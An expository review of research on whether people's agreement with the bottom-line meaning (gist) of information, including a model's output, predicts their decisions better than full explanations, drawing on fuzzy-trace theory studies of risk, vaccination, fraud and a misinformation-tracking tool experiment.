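# Gist endorsement and full explanations as predictors of human decisions about model output

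## What does it mean to endorse the gist of a model's output?

Gist endorsement is a person's stated agreement with a sentence that expresses the bottom-line meaning of some information. Psychologists have used such sentences to study how people decide about medicines, sex and vaccines. A small group of researchers now applies them to machine learning, where the information is a model's output, meaning the score, label or recommendation that a doctor, lender or content moderator has to act on.

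Much of the work on making models understandable has aimed at full explanations, meaning detailed accounts of how or why a model produced its output. Engineers provide them in the hope that people who know how a model works will understand its output and trust it for good reasons. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, noted that little empirical evidence supported that hope. This raises the question of whether agreeing with the gist of an output predicts a person's decision better than seeing a full explanation does. No published experiment appears to compare the two directly. The available studies make narrower comparisons, some of which can be mistaken for this one unless the reader checks what the researchers measured.

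### Gist and verbatim detail

The idea of gist comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain memory and decision making. According to the theory, a person who takes in information forms several mental representations of it in parallel. The verbatim representation holds the exact surface content, such as a figure or a wording. Gist representations are imprecise and hold what the information means to that person in context. People do not need to work out the gist from stored verbatim details, so they can have either without the other.

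Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, illustrate the difference between verbatim memory and gist with an imagined tool that tracks how a news article spreads online. The tool reports that 52.37% of the article's shares come from the most active 10% of accounts. Asked about this percentage, a person relying on verbatim memory would answer "52.37%", while a person relying on gist might answer "suspiciously high", because it is well above what one would normally expect and may point to a coordinated campaign. The gist answer requires a rough idea of how concentrated sharing usually is, which the tool does not show.

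Rounding a number does not produce its gist. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses a model that classifies online behaviour as malicious or harmless with 52.4% accuracy. A computer scientist who knows that the two classes are equally common will read that as essentially no accuracy, since flipping a coin would score 50%. Two almost identical percentages thus have opposite gists, "a lot" and "nothing".

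Gists also differ in precision, and how much precision a person needs depends on the decision. A moderator deciding whether to look into the article at all needs only a categorical gist: there is some sign of coordination, or there is none. If there is a second article, with a figure of 41%, and the moderator has time to investigate only one, the categorical gist is no longer enough, because both articles look suspicious. The moderator then needs an ordinal gist (the first is more concentrated than the second). The exact figure would matter only under something like a platform rule that sends every article above 52.5% to review, since the first article, at 52.37%, would fall just below that threshold. Fuzzy-trace theory's central claim about decisions is that most adults tend to rely on the least precise representation that still distinguishes the options.

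*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) applies the claim to two choice problems that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The gamble has an expected value of $1.39 million, yet many people take the certain million. In the second, they choose between a 0.11 chance of $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise, and many choose the chance of $5 million. Classical expected-utility theory does not allow that pair of choices, because the second problem is the first with a 0.89 chance of $1 million removed from both options. On Reyna's account, people see the first problem as a categorical gist, "some money" against "some money or none", and choose the certain money. In the second, both options are "some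 money or none", so people move to the ordinal gist, less money against more, and choose the larger prize.

Exact figures still have some effect on decisions. When people choose between saving 200 of 600 lives for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, most prefer the certain option. Reyna notes that this preference weakens if the gamble offers a one-third chance of saving 630, which raises its expected value to 210, and that the size of the change depends partly on how numerate people are. So even if gist predicts decisions best, a measure of detail may add incremental prediction, meaning that it improves a forecast that already includes the other measures.

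Reyna, Edelson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, argue in two steps that a question about gist should predict what people do. A question works best as a cue when it matches the form in which memory holds the information, so a crude question about meaning should retrieve gist. And because people rely on gist when they decide, their answers should predict their decisions. The argument is most convincing when people already have an impression in memory, as most adults do of the flu vaccine. Someone who sees a concentration figure from an unfamiliar tool may have no such impression, and asking them whether they endorse the statement that the figure is suspiciously high could itself supply the gist.

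### What an output means and how it came about

Fuzzy-trace theory distinguishes representations by their precision, and Broniatowski's report for NIST adds a distinction by subject. In the report, an interpretation relates an output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, often so that somebody can improve the system. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, while the driver's interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

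In his longer, medical example, a model estimates a 5% to 10% probability that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial and advises the physician against prescribing antibiotics. An explanation would only list the model's coefficients and the patient's values on each variable (sore throat, fever, swollen tonsils and so on) and show how they combine into that probability. An interpretation, unlike the explanation, would include what is good or bad for people, namely that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping, that they could cause unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people by promoting resistance.

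Broniatowski adds that an expert physician might prescribe anyway, on the view that "it's better to be safe than sorry". That gist also fits the same 5% to 10%, so an output can have more than one gist. Whoever writes the statement that participants agree or disagree with has to choose one, and a participant who understood the output but drew a different conclusion from it may score low.

Interpretation and explanation are also not always easy to tell apart. In another of Broniatowski's cases, an algorithm recommends rejecting a rental applicant. He classes the statement that the applicant is a risk for lack of a rental history as an interpretation, because the applicant can learn from it what to do about the problem. In the next paragraph, he gives nearly the same sentence ("Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history") as an example of a causal explanation. The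 distinction is easier to defend if it is based on purpose rather than on the kind of sentence.

Verbatim detail is also different from a full explanation. The figure of 52.37% is verbatim detail, but it does not explain how the tool works. A description of how the tool ranks accounts and adds up their shares is an explanation, and a reader can take a gist from it, such as "it looks for a few people posting a lot". Broniatowski places explanations closer to the verbatim end but does not equate them with verbatim detail. So an experiment in which people do better with a gist than with raw figures is only indirect evidence about explanations.

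Making sense of a model's output and being able to explain how it arose may be distinct concepts whose ratings from ordinary users mostly rise and fall together. In their 2020 pilot, Gleaves and colleagues had people try prototype systems that build machine-learning models automatically, then fill in a long questionnaire. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer alike, put the two concepts into separate groups with a modest correlation of 0.33. But the analysis used only 43 people's answers to 39 composite items, and an item about explaining the reasoning behind predictions belonged to both groups. When Gleaves and Broniatowski gave refined versions of the two scales to 205 online workers in 2024, the scores correlated at 0.74.

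### Three comparisons in one question

Three different comparisons can pass for a test of gist against explanation.

One comparison is between things that people are shown. An experimenter gives some participants a gist and others the details, and checks whether their decisions differ. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. It uses "gist" and "verbatim" for two forms of feedback from an AI system, whereas fuzzy-trace theory had used the words for mental representations. The 2024 misinformation-tool experiment by Gleaves and Broniatowski also centres on such a comparison. Its gist intervention is material added by the experimenter that states what an output means for the decision. If participants are assigned at random, the experimenter can conclude that the material caused any difference in their decisions. Participants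 don't have to agree with what they are shown, though, and someone who reads "this is suspiciously high" may think it nonsense.

In a comparison between responses, researchers ask each person whether the share was suspiciously high and what it was (52.37%), then check which answer correlates with the decision. This test follows most directly from fuzzy-trace theory. For instance, Marti, Hamdy and Broniatowski, in *Gist Representations and Decision-Making Processes Affecting Antibiotic Prescribing for Children*, found that clinicians' gist representations were distinct from their verbatim estimates of risk, and that the gists mediated the effect of the patient's case on prescribing. Such results don't cover full explanations, because recalling or estimating a figure differs from reading an account of how a model works.

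Researchers can also compare people's ratings of a system's interpretability and explainability. Gleaves and Broniatowski measured interpretability by agreement with items such as "The system's results make sense to me", and explainability by agreement with items such as "I can explain how the system generated its output". Neither item names a particular gist. A user who finds 52.37% alarming and a user who takes it for an ordinary level of sharing can both give the first item the highest rating, though one of them has misread the output. In the presentation *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings are easy to collect but cannot reveal misinterpretation. They therefore propose to measure gist endorsement alongside the ratings and observed decisions, in a study of physicians and medical students who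 receive a model's advice on antibiotics. The presentation has no results yet.

Comparing gist endorsement with full explanations as predictors of a decision means comparing a person's response with something the person is shown. People endorse a gist after interpreting the output, whereas they read an explanation before responding, if they read it at all. This mismatch favours endorsement as a predictor.

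Suppose 200 people use the sharing tool, and half of them receive a full explanation. Of the 100 who receive it, 60 agree that the figure is suspiciously high, compared with 50 of the 100 who don't. In both groups, nine out of ten people who agree flag the article, as do one out of ten who disagree. That makes 58 flags among those with the explanation and 50 among those without. Knowing whether someone received the explanation therefore changes the predicted chance of flagging by 8 percentage points, while knowing whether they agreed with the gist changes it by 80. The explanation still affected flagging in this example, entirely by changing how many people agreed with the gist. A researcher who compared the two predictors would find that endorsement predicts flagging much better, and might wrongly conclude that the explanation had almost no effect.

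Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues propose to test whether agreement with gists mediates between a model's output and the human decision. If it does, endorsement and explanation are hardly rivals, because an explanation would be one of several things that can lead a person to a gist. Some people would reach the gist more easily than others. Broniatowski's review suggests that numerate readers and those with technical training can more easily draw meaning from a detailed account.

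Endorsement also gains an advantage from wording. The closer a sentence is to the decision, the better agreement with it predicts the decision, and the less we learn from that prediction. Someone who agrees that "this share is suspiciously high" still has a step to take before flagging the article, whereas someone who agrees that "this article is part of a coordinated campaign" has almost none. In the 2024 experiment, the items that Gleaves and Broniatowski call gist judgements were of the second kind. They were the outcome to be explained, so nobody can also use them there as an independent predictor of it.

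### Predicting a decision and improving it

A measure can predict people's decisions accurately even when those decisions are wrong. Suppose the tool wrongly labels an ordinary article as part of a coordinated campaign, and 100 people see the label. Eighty endorse its gist, and 76 of them flag the article. Of the 20 who do not endorse the gist, 2 flag it anyway. Predictions based on endorsement would be right for 94 of the 100 people, but 78 people would have made the wrong decision. The predictions would be this accurate because nearly everyone who endorsed the mistaken gist acted on it.

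Fuzzy-trace theory allows for mistaken gists. Reyna's case for gist thinking depends on people getting the correct gist, the one that captures what matters for the decision. In a vaccination study by Reyna and her colleagues, respondents who agreed with mistaken gists such as "I feel fine now, so it is unnecessary to get the flu vaccine" were less likely to have had the vaccine. Their agreement was informative about their behaviour and reflected a misunderstanding of what prevention is for.

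The terms reliance and overreliance help distinguish prediction from quality. Reliance is following a model's advice, as 78% of people did in the example. Overreliance is following that advice when it is wrong, as all 78 of them did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on a study in which nearly 800 people used an AI dermatology tool, describes how a polished explanation can leave users convinced of a wrong diagnosis. The effect was much weaker, though still present, among people with clinical training.

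Discernment is how far a person's judgements differ between cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no. Gleaves and Broniatowski use the word for the ability to tell links that belong to coordinated campaigns from links that do not. Measuring it requires both kinds of case. Suppose that another 100 people see the tool put the same label on an article that does belong to a campaign, and that 78 of them flag it. Reliance is again 78%, but this time relying on the tool leads people to the right answer. Because people flagged the innocent article and the coordinated one equally often, their discernment is zero, and they are right half the time over the two articles together. If added material reduced the wrong flags to 30 without changing the 78 right ones, discernment would rise to 48 percentage points. Reliance would fall to 54%, so researchers who measured success by agreement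 with the model would count the change as a failure.

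## Does agreeing with a gist predict decisions where no model is involved?

Gist endorsement as a measure comes from research on why teenagers take risks. Some studies had found that people who saw a behaviour as risky did it less, and others that they did it more. In *Explaining Contradictory Relations Between Risk Perception and Risk Taking*, Mills, Reyna and Estrada (2007; full study published 2008) proposed that the wording of the questions caused the contradiction. They asked 596 adolescents about the risks of sex in several ways and compared each set of answers with the adolescents' risk taking.

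Later researchers have mostly adapted the same five scales. White, Gummerum and Hanoch, in *Adolescents’ and Young Adults’ Online Risk Taking*, reprinted the original items, including these ("STD" is a sexually transmitted disease):

| Scale | Intended to retrieve | Sample item | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical risk | gist | "It only takes ONCE to get pregnant or get an STD" | strongly disagree to strongly agree |
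| Gist principles | gist | "Better to be safe than sorry" | tick if you agree |
| Global risk | gist | "Overall, for you, which of the following best describes the risk of having sex?" | none, low, medium or high |
| Specific risk | verbatim detail | "I am likely to have an STD by age 25" | very unlikely to very likely |
| Quantitative risk | verbatim detail | "What are the chances that you have an STD?" | 0% to 100% |

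Mills and colleagues compared two kinds of response from the same adolescents. Those who reported a higher risk on the verbatim scales behaved more riskily, while those who reported a higher risk on the gist scales behaved less riskily. Agreement with simple categorical principles went with the least risk taking. Participants read no explanations, so the result concerns gist against remembered or estimated detail.

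### How wording can reverse a correlation

If a researcher asks two seventeen-year-olds how likely they are to have an STD, one who has often had unprotected sex might think back over what she has done and say 20%, while one who has never had sex might say 0%. Across many such pairs, higher estimates go with riskier behaviour because people base their estimates on what they have done.

The researcher then asks whether they agree that it only takes once to get pregnant or get an STD. Each can answer from a general belief about sex and risk, without thinking about her own past. If that belief discourages unprotected sex, the second teenager is more likely to hold it strongly. Across many pairs, agreement with this statement goes with safer behaviour. Mills and colleagues call the first relation "reflective", because perceived risk reflects what people have done, and the second "protective".

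A small change in wording may be enough to move an item from the gist group to the verbatim group. In most of the gist items, "you" means people in general, but the global-risk item asks about the risk "for you". When White and colleagues adapted that item to online risks, the answers correlated with the two verbatim scales at .15 and .17, about as strongly as with the gist-principles scale (.18). They suspect that "you" made some respondents think about their own past.

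This account of the reversal is plausible, but it doesn't depend much on the difference between gist and verbatim detail. The scales differ in the risks they cover as well as in precision. The quantitative item is about a person's own risk given what she has done, while most of the categorical items are about how dangerous a behaviour is for anyone who engages in it. A teenager who has never had sex can consistently put her own chances at 0% and believe that unprotected sex is very dangerous. If researchers asked what percentage of people would catch an STD by continuing to have unprotected sex, the answers might well correlate negatively with risky behaviour too, even though the question is precise.

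One result from this line of research comes closer to isolating the effect of precision. It compares two statements that both express a dislike of risk and mean almost the same thing: the categorical "no risk is better than some risk" and the ordinal "less risk is better than more risk". Young adolescents who thought about starting to have sex in the categorical way were about half as likely to have done so as those who thought about it in the ordinal way. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* (Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues, 2021) describes the general pattern, in which people who take risks are more likely to endorse the ordinal statement and people who avoid risks are more likely to endorse the categorical one. Reyna, Estrada and others repeated the finding in 2011, in a study that compared adolescents with young adults. This is better evidence for fuzzy-trace theory than the change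 of sign. But both statements are gists, so the result shows that one gist can predict better than a slightly more precise one, not that either predicts better than an exact figure.

Research on flu vaccination gives some idea of what happens when questions cover the same subject with different precision. In their 2025 survey, Reyna and colleagues asked respondents to rate the overall risk of getting the vaccine as none, low, medium or high, and to estimate eleven percentages about its dangers, such as the probability of a negative reaction. Among the 722 students in the survey, both sets of answers correlated negatively with the intention to get vaccinated. The percentages had a small positive coefficient only in a regression that also included the gist measures.

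An earlier flu study did find opposite signs for verbatim and gist scales. In *A Fuzzy-Trace Theory Account of Contradictory Relations Between Risk Perception and Risk-Taking*, Brust-Renck, Reyna and colleagues (2014) surveyed 826 people and found that higher verbatim scores went with less vaccination and higher gist scores with more. However, some of the verbatim scales measured the perceived risk of the vaccine rather than of flu, and people who think a vaccine is dangerous have an obvious reason to refuse it, whatever form of memory they draw on. Only the scales about flu itself repeat the puzzle from research on sexual risk-taking, where people who take more risks correctly report being in more danger.

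### Do gist items predict better than figures?

The size of a correlation matters more than its sign when comparing two predictors, because a measure that correlates with behaviour at −.40 predicts it as well as one that correlates at +.40. The later studies reported enough numbers to make this comparison, and gist was not always the better predictor.

White and colleagues rewrote the five scales to cover two online risks, giving out personal details and befriending strangers. Their participants were 122 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 172 young adults aged 18 to 24, all at schools, colleges or universities in south-west England. Reliability measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale, with a maximum of 1. It was .75 for the nine categorical items, .64 for the fourteen gist principles and .81 for the two specific-risk items. White and colleagues then statistically combined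 the three gist scales into one score and the two verbatim scales into another.

The main outcome was how likely participants thought they were to take such risks in the coming year. The gist score correlated with these intentions at −.38 in both age groups. The verbatim score correlated with them at .34 among the adolescents and at .15 among the young adults, which was not statistically significant. In a regression for the whole sample that also included age and past behaviour, the coefficients were −.38 for gist and .25 for verbatim. Including the two scores raised the variance explained from 3% to 24%. So gist predicted intentions somewhat better, but the verbatim score still improved the prediction.

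The results for behaviour are weaker. Adolescents who had shared personal details in the previous year had lower gist scores (a correlation of −.24) and higher verbatim scores (.19). Befriending strangers correlated .23 with verbatim scores and −.12 with gist scores, and the gist correlation was not significant. Among the young adults, neither score was noticeably related to what they had done. From this study alone, we could say that agreeing with a gist is related to what young people say they will do online, but we could say very little about what they actually do.

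Gist measures predicted less well when Nolte and colleagues applied the scales to fraud. They showed 701 American online workers a letter claiming that the reader had won $500,000 and could collect it by calling an "activation number". The study again measured an intention, in this case willingness to call. Taken one at a time, the gist measures had coefficients of −.12 (categorical risk) and −.16 (global risk), and the verbatim measures had coefficients of .28 (specific risk) and .17 (quantitative risk). All four had the sign that fuzzy-trace theory predicts, but the verbatim measures were the stronger predictors. The coefficient for the thirteen gist principles, such as "better safe than sorry", was close to zero (.02).

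The low reliability of the gist-principles scale (.49) can't be the whole explanation. Unreliable scales make correlations look smaller than they are, and on the usual assumptions a reliability of .49 shrinks a correlation to about 0.7 times its true size (the square root of .49). A true correlation of −.30 would still have appeared as about −.21, which a sample of 701 people is easily large enough to detect. A more likely problem is that the statements were too general. Almost anyone can agree that it is better to be safe than sorry and still think that this particular letter is worth a phone call. The categorical items may have predicted poorly because nearly everyone agreed with them, since their average was 3.17 on a scale that ends at 4.

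In the same study, people's ratings of this letter were far better predictors. The coefficient was .74 for how beneficial they thought the offer was and −.41 for how risky. Nolte and colleagues did not class these ratings as gist measures, but the ratings are imprecise judgements of what a specific message means for the reader, so they resemble the gist of a model's output more than a proverb about safety does. The ratings were also collected right alongside the question about calling, so some people may have made their answers consistent with one another.

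When Nolte and colleagues put all the predictors into one regression, none of the five fuzzy-trace scales was significant. After they removed four predictors that overlapped heavily with others, including both verbatim scales, global risk was again significant, but its coefficient was small (−.07). They report that this regression explained 100% of the variation by their chosen measure. That is implausible for survey data, so the individual coefficients are a safer guide than the overall fit.

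In an experiment within the letter study, Nolte and colleagues told half of the participants to focus on the letter's exact details and the other half to imagine summing it up for friends or family in a sentence or two. Average willingness to call, on a seven-point scale, was 3.78 in the first group and 3.51 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although gist scores correlated with decisions, the instruction to sum up the letter did not clearly change them. It may have been too brief to change how people thought.

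The strongest results for gist come from the 2025 flu survey. It covered the 722 students and 185 members of the public, and measured both intentions and whether people had been vaccinated in the past year. Reyna and colleagues used four gist measures:

- a single question about the vaccine's overall risks;
- a single question about its overall benefits;
- three items expressing the mistaken gist that people who feel fine don't need a vaccine, with reliabilities of .85 among the students and .82 among the public;
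- eleven principles of social responsibility, such as "You should not hurt other people by giving them the flu", with reliabilities of .91 and .96.

Among the students, the principles correlated with intentions at .68, perceived benefits at .57, the mistaken gist at −.57 and perceived risks at −.23. All four correlations were stronger among members of the public, with the principles reaching .84 and perceived benefits .82. A regression containing only demographic details, knowledge about flu and access to the vaccine explained 14% of the variance in students' intentions and 5% in their vaccination behaviour. Adding the gist measures and the percentage estimates of risk raised these figures to 58% and 32%. Among the public, the explained variance rose from 57% to 80% for intentions and from 42% to 58% for behaviour. The percentage estimates contributed little among the students and nothing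 significant among the public.

Gist predicted both intentions and behaviour clearly better than verbatim detail did, but the survey measured more kinds of gist. The two best predictors were the gist of the vaccine's benefits and the principles of responsibility. The survey had no percentage question about benefits and no precise counterpart to the principles. Reyna and colleagues measured only the vaccine's risk in both forms. The single global-risk question predicted students' intentions and behaviour when they controlled for the percentages. Among members of the public, it predicted intentions only when they left out the demographic variables, and it did not predict behaviour in either case. When gist and verbatim detail are compared on risk alone, the advantage of gist is therefore much smaller than the overall figures suggest.

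Reyna and colleagues also tested how well the questions about overall risks and benefits distinguished vaccinated people from unvaccinated people. They classed people as favourable to the vaccine if they rated its benefits as medium or high and its risks as low or none. This group included 78% of the vaccinated students, but also 52% of the unvaccinated ones. Among members of the public, the figures were 92% and 42%. That is useful for two questions that take a few seconds to answer, but predicting students' behaviour from them alone would lead to many mistakes.

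The flu survey measured past behaviour. Its first question was whether the respondent had been vaccinated in the past year, and the gist items came later. Someone who has just reported skipping the vaccine may justify skipping it by agreeing that it is unnecessary. Reyna and colleagues accept that behaviour can change perceptions but argue that this effect is generally weaker than the effect of perceptions on behaviour, though their survey can't show which is stronger. White and colleagues also measured past behaviour, and neither they nor Nolte and colleagues followed people up to see what they did next.

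### When the item almost states the decision

In the 2014 flu study, agreement with simple values had the highest correlations of any measure. Brust-Renck and colleagues give the example "Better to get the flu vaccine than to risk getting the flu". Somebody who agrees with that sentence would presumably intend to get vaccinated, unless they had trouble getting to a clinic or had not thought about what they were agreeing to. Because the sentence ranks the two options, a high correlation between agreeing with it and intending to get the vaccine might only show that people give similar answers to similar questions.

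The same problem affects many of the original items about sex. "When in doubt about having sex, delay or avoid it" is advice about what to do, and another item is about having a responsibility to wait. In the online study, agreeing that accepting unknown friends is worth the risk of bullying lowered a participant's gist score, and the outcome included the intention to make unknown friends. None of the verbatim items in these studies contains a recommendation. A person can say that her chance of having an STD is 5% and still decide either way about sex. So the gist scales had an advantage in wording, in addition to any advantage they had in precision.

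The correlations fit this objection fairly well. In the flu survey, the question about the vaccine's overall risks contains no recommendation, and it was the weakest of the four gist measures. The mistaken gist, which includes the word "unnecessary", was a much stronger predictor. In the fraud study, the general principles had little to do with the decision about the letter and predicted nothing. The question about the vaccine's overall benefits fits less well, because it also contains no recommendation but was among the best predictors. However, "benefits for you" is close to an overall verdict on whether the vaccine is worth having.

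If fuzzy-trace theory is right, the gist people use to decide should be close to the decision, so similar wording is expected and is no objection to the correlation between them. According to the theory, people store simple values such as "it is bad to hurt other people", are reminded of these values by the gist of their options, and choose by applying the values to the options. If that is how people decide, a good measure of the last step before a choice will inevitably resemble the choice, and removing everything that resembles it would remove what researchers want to measure.

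Some evidence also supports the reply. The statements "no risk is better than some risk" and "less risk is better than more risk" don't mention sex, yet adolescents' preference between them was related to whether they had started having sex. In the flu survey, the gist measures still predicted both outcomes after controlling for knowledge and, among the students, social norms. Mills, Estrada and Reyna (2008), in *Reducing Risk Taking in Adolescence*, describe a randomised trial in which one group of adolescents took an established course on sexual risk and another took a version rewritten to emphasise gist. White and colleagues report that, a year later, adolescents who had taken the rewritten course were less likely to have engaged in risky sexual behaviour than those in the other groups. Overlapping questionnaire wording can't explain this difference, because the groups were randomly assigned.

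None of these points fully answers the objection. The two statements about risk are almost synonymous, but they don't favour abstinence equally. Abstaining is the obvious way to have no risk of pregnancy or an STD, while someone who uses a condom has less risk and can be comfortable with the second statement. Statistical controls for knowledge don't answer the objection either, because the gist items overlap with the outcome, and people with the same knowledge of flu can still restate their intention as a principle. The trial shows that teaching people a gist can change what they do, but not that their agreement with a sentence is a good measure of whether they have learned the gist.

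The reply also does not address how much a gist item adds to a more direct question, such as whether people intend to get vaccinated. Gist endorsement would be more informative if it predicted later behaviour among people who had stated the same intention, or if it could be measured before they had considered the decision. None of the online, fraud or flu studies tested either possibility. Their high correlations fit the theory's account of how people choose, but could also arise if people were restating a choice they had already made.

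### When the options are fully described

The case for gist endorsement relies on fuzzy-trace theory's claim that people base decisions on the least precise gist that distinguishes their options. Much of the evidence for this claim comes from framing problems. In one, 600 lives are at risk, and most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the experimenter describes the same options as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody dies, people tend to gamble.

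The theory explains this with categorical gists, as it does the Allais choices. In the version about lives saved, saving some people is better than saving some or none, which favours the certain option. In the version about deaths, some deaths are worse than some or none, which favours the gamble. The gists differ because the usual description of the certain option mentions only the people who are saved or only the people who die. If participants instead read that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not, "some saved" still looks better than "none saved", but "some not saved" looks worse than the chance that everyone is saved. These comparisons favour opposite options and cancel out. The same happens in the version about deaths, so the theory predicts that people will choose alike in both.

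Earlier experiments had typically found that framing effects disappear when the options are described completely, but they usually gave complete descriptions to fewer than 100 participants. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and saw the options described either only as gains or only as losses. With the usual incomplete descriptions, people chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when the options were described as gains and 47.5% of the time when they were described as losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The framing effect was less than half as large but did not disappear, which replicated a result that DeKay and a colleague had published in 2024.

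DeKay tried three versions of fuzzy-trace theory, which differ in how people compare statements such as "some not saved" and "none saved". None of them predicts a framing effect for complete descriptions. They accounted reasonably well for the other differences between the 18 versions of the problem, so categories such as "some" and "none" seem to capture a large part of how people choose. The model that also explained the framing effect for complete descriptions treats valence as a matter of degree, so "400 people will not be saved" is bad, but less bad than "no people will be saved". DeKay chose the weighting to fit the new data, which makes a good fit less impressive, but the model with the same weighting also did best on the data from 2024.

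DeKay concludes that fuzzy-trace theory and its rivals would benefit from becoming more continuous and less categorical. The experiment compared descriptions shown to people and did not ask anyone to endorse a gist, so it did not test endorsement as a measure. But it weakens the reason for expecting a single categorical sentence to capture everything that matters for a choice. Two people can agree that an outcome is bad but differ in how bad they think it is, and if that difference affects their choices, a yes-or-no measure of endorsement will miss it.

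## What did the main experiment on the gist of model output find?

The fullest test of gist with a tool's output is a misinformation experiment that Gleaves and Broniatowski published in 2024. They had 205 people use Information Tracer, which tracks how a link to a news article spreads across social media, and judge whether the link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone received a detailed account of how the tool calculates its figures. A randomly chosen half also received a gist intervention, which was a second tutorial about what the figures mean for that judgement. Participants also rated the tool, which allows a comparison between kinds of rating, though it is weaker than the comparison between the two groups.

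### The pilot behind the rating scales

The rating scales came from the 2020 pilot, which Gleaves and colleagues ran at an event where four teams of software developers had each built one of the prototypes. The users were data scientists and specialists in fields such as botany, conflict studies and counter-terrorism, and most received $40 an hour. Only half of the 86 people recruited tested a system.

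Gleaves and colleagues used a questionnaire with 96 rating items, most of them in pairs such as "The system's results make sense to me" and "The system's results do NOT make sense to me". Averaging the two answers, with the negative one reversed, cancels out any tendency to agree with everything. Using factor analysis, they sorted the paired items into four groups, which they named discovery (finding new things in the data), interpretability, explainability and visualisation.

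The evidence was much stronger for an interpretability group of items than for an explainability group. A loading measures how closely an item belongs to a group, and values near 1 are high. Three items about making sense of the results had loadings between 0.87 and 0.94 on interpretability. The highest loading on explainability was 0.54, and that item had a higher loading on interpretability (0.64).

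The pilot also did not relate the ratings to the quality of anyone's decisions. Gleaves and colleagues instead checked which users gave high ratings. People who did well on tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection (the tendency to override a tempting wrong answer) rated the systems as more interpretable, but nothing significantly predicted the explainability ratings. These regressions used only 38 people, two of whom had tested the fourth system, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

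For the 2024 experiment, Gleaves and Broniatowski kept three pairs of items for each of discovery, interpretability and explainability. They left the interpretability items almost unchanged and reworded the explainability items to ask about the system's "output" instead of its "predictions", which suits a tool that mostly counts posts.

### The task

Gleaves and Broniatowski recruited participants in the summer of 2021 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded 17 of the 240 people who completed the survey for failing an attention check and another 18 for not completing the tutorial. About three-quarters of the remaining 205 had at least a four-year college degree.

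Chen, Aslett and colleagues (2021), in *An Automatic Framework to Continuously Monitor Multi-Platform Information Spread*, describe how Information Tracer works. It collects posts containing a link from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, and calculates several indicators of how the link spread. Three of them mattered in the experiment:

- the breakout score, which is the number of platforms where the link was popular, meaning that it drew more than 100 interactions such as likes, shares and replies;
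- the average number of tweets per user who shared the link;
- the percentage of tweets that came from the most active 10% of those users.

Each participant judged one link, chosen at random from three. All three led to false articles about COVID-19, and participants knew from the tutorial that every link in the study was misinformation. They had to judge whether accounts were coordinating to spread the article, whatever they thought of its content. Gleaves and Broniatowski classified the links by comparing the tool's figures with its averages for other links:

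| Indicator | Definitely coordinated | Possibly coordinated | Not coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout score | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average tweets per user | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Tweets from the most active 10% | 19.51% | 16.78% | 11.11% |

The "definitely coordinated" link was above average on all three indicators, and the "not coordinated" link was at or below average on all three. The "possibly coordinated" link was well above average only on its breakout score.

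Gleaves and Broniatowski call the tutorial that everyone received "verbatim", but it was closer to a full explanation than to verbatim detail. It described how the tool works and how it calculates each indicator, in text and in an optional video. For instance, participants read that a link breaks out on a platform "if there are more than 100 interactions with the URL", and then read three worked examples with scores of 0, 1 and 2. The tutorial left out why anyone would want to know the breakout score and what a score of 2 might suggest.

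The gist tutorial was titled "The Bottom Line" and listed signs of a possible campaign. In the part on the breakout score, participants read that "a high score might indicate a coordinated misinformation campaign", because an article shared on more platforms can reach and manipulate more people. They also read that "most URLs have a breakout score of 1 or lower". The passages on the other two indicators also linked a higher-than-average figure to a possible campaign and explained why.

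After practising on the tutorial's example, participants looked up their assigned link, rated eight statements about it and reported the tool's exact figures. Then they rated the tool. The main scales, with their reliabilities, were:

| Scale | Sample item | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Gist judgements of the link | "This URL is part of a coordinated misinformation campaign" | .80 |
| Interpretability of the tool | "I can explain what the system's results mean" | .91 |
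| Explainability of the tool | "The system allowed me to see how it generated its output" | .89 |

Half the items on each scale were negative versions of the others. The gist judgements ran from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The outcome of the experiment was each person's coordination rating, which was their average over the eight statements.

### The effect of the gist tutorial

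The gist tutorial made no detectable difference to coordination ratings averaged over the three links (p = .55). However, a tutorial that helps people distinguish the links should raise ratings of a coordinated link and lower ratings of an uncoordinated one, and these changes can cancel out in the average. The relevant test is the interaction between tutorial and link, which measures whether the tutorial changed the differences between links, and it was significant (F(2,199) = 3.74, p = .03).

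The average ratings in each group follow from the regression coefficients that Gleaves and Broniatowski report:

| Link | Detailed tutorial only | With gist tutorial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely coordinated | 0.16 | 0.60 | +0.44 |
| Possibly coordinated | 0.01 | 0.44 | +0.43 |
| Not coordinated | −0.86 | −1.43 | −0.57 |

The gist tutorial roughly doubled discernment between the definitely coordinated and the uncoordinated link, from 1.02 points without it (0.16 minus −0.86) to 2.03 points with it (0.60 minus −1.43). The gap between the possibly coordinated and the uncoordinated link also grew, from 0.87 to 1.87 points.

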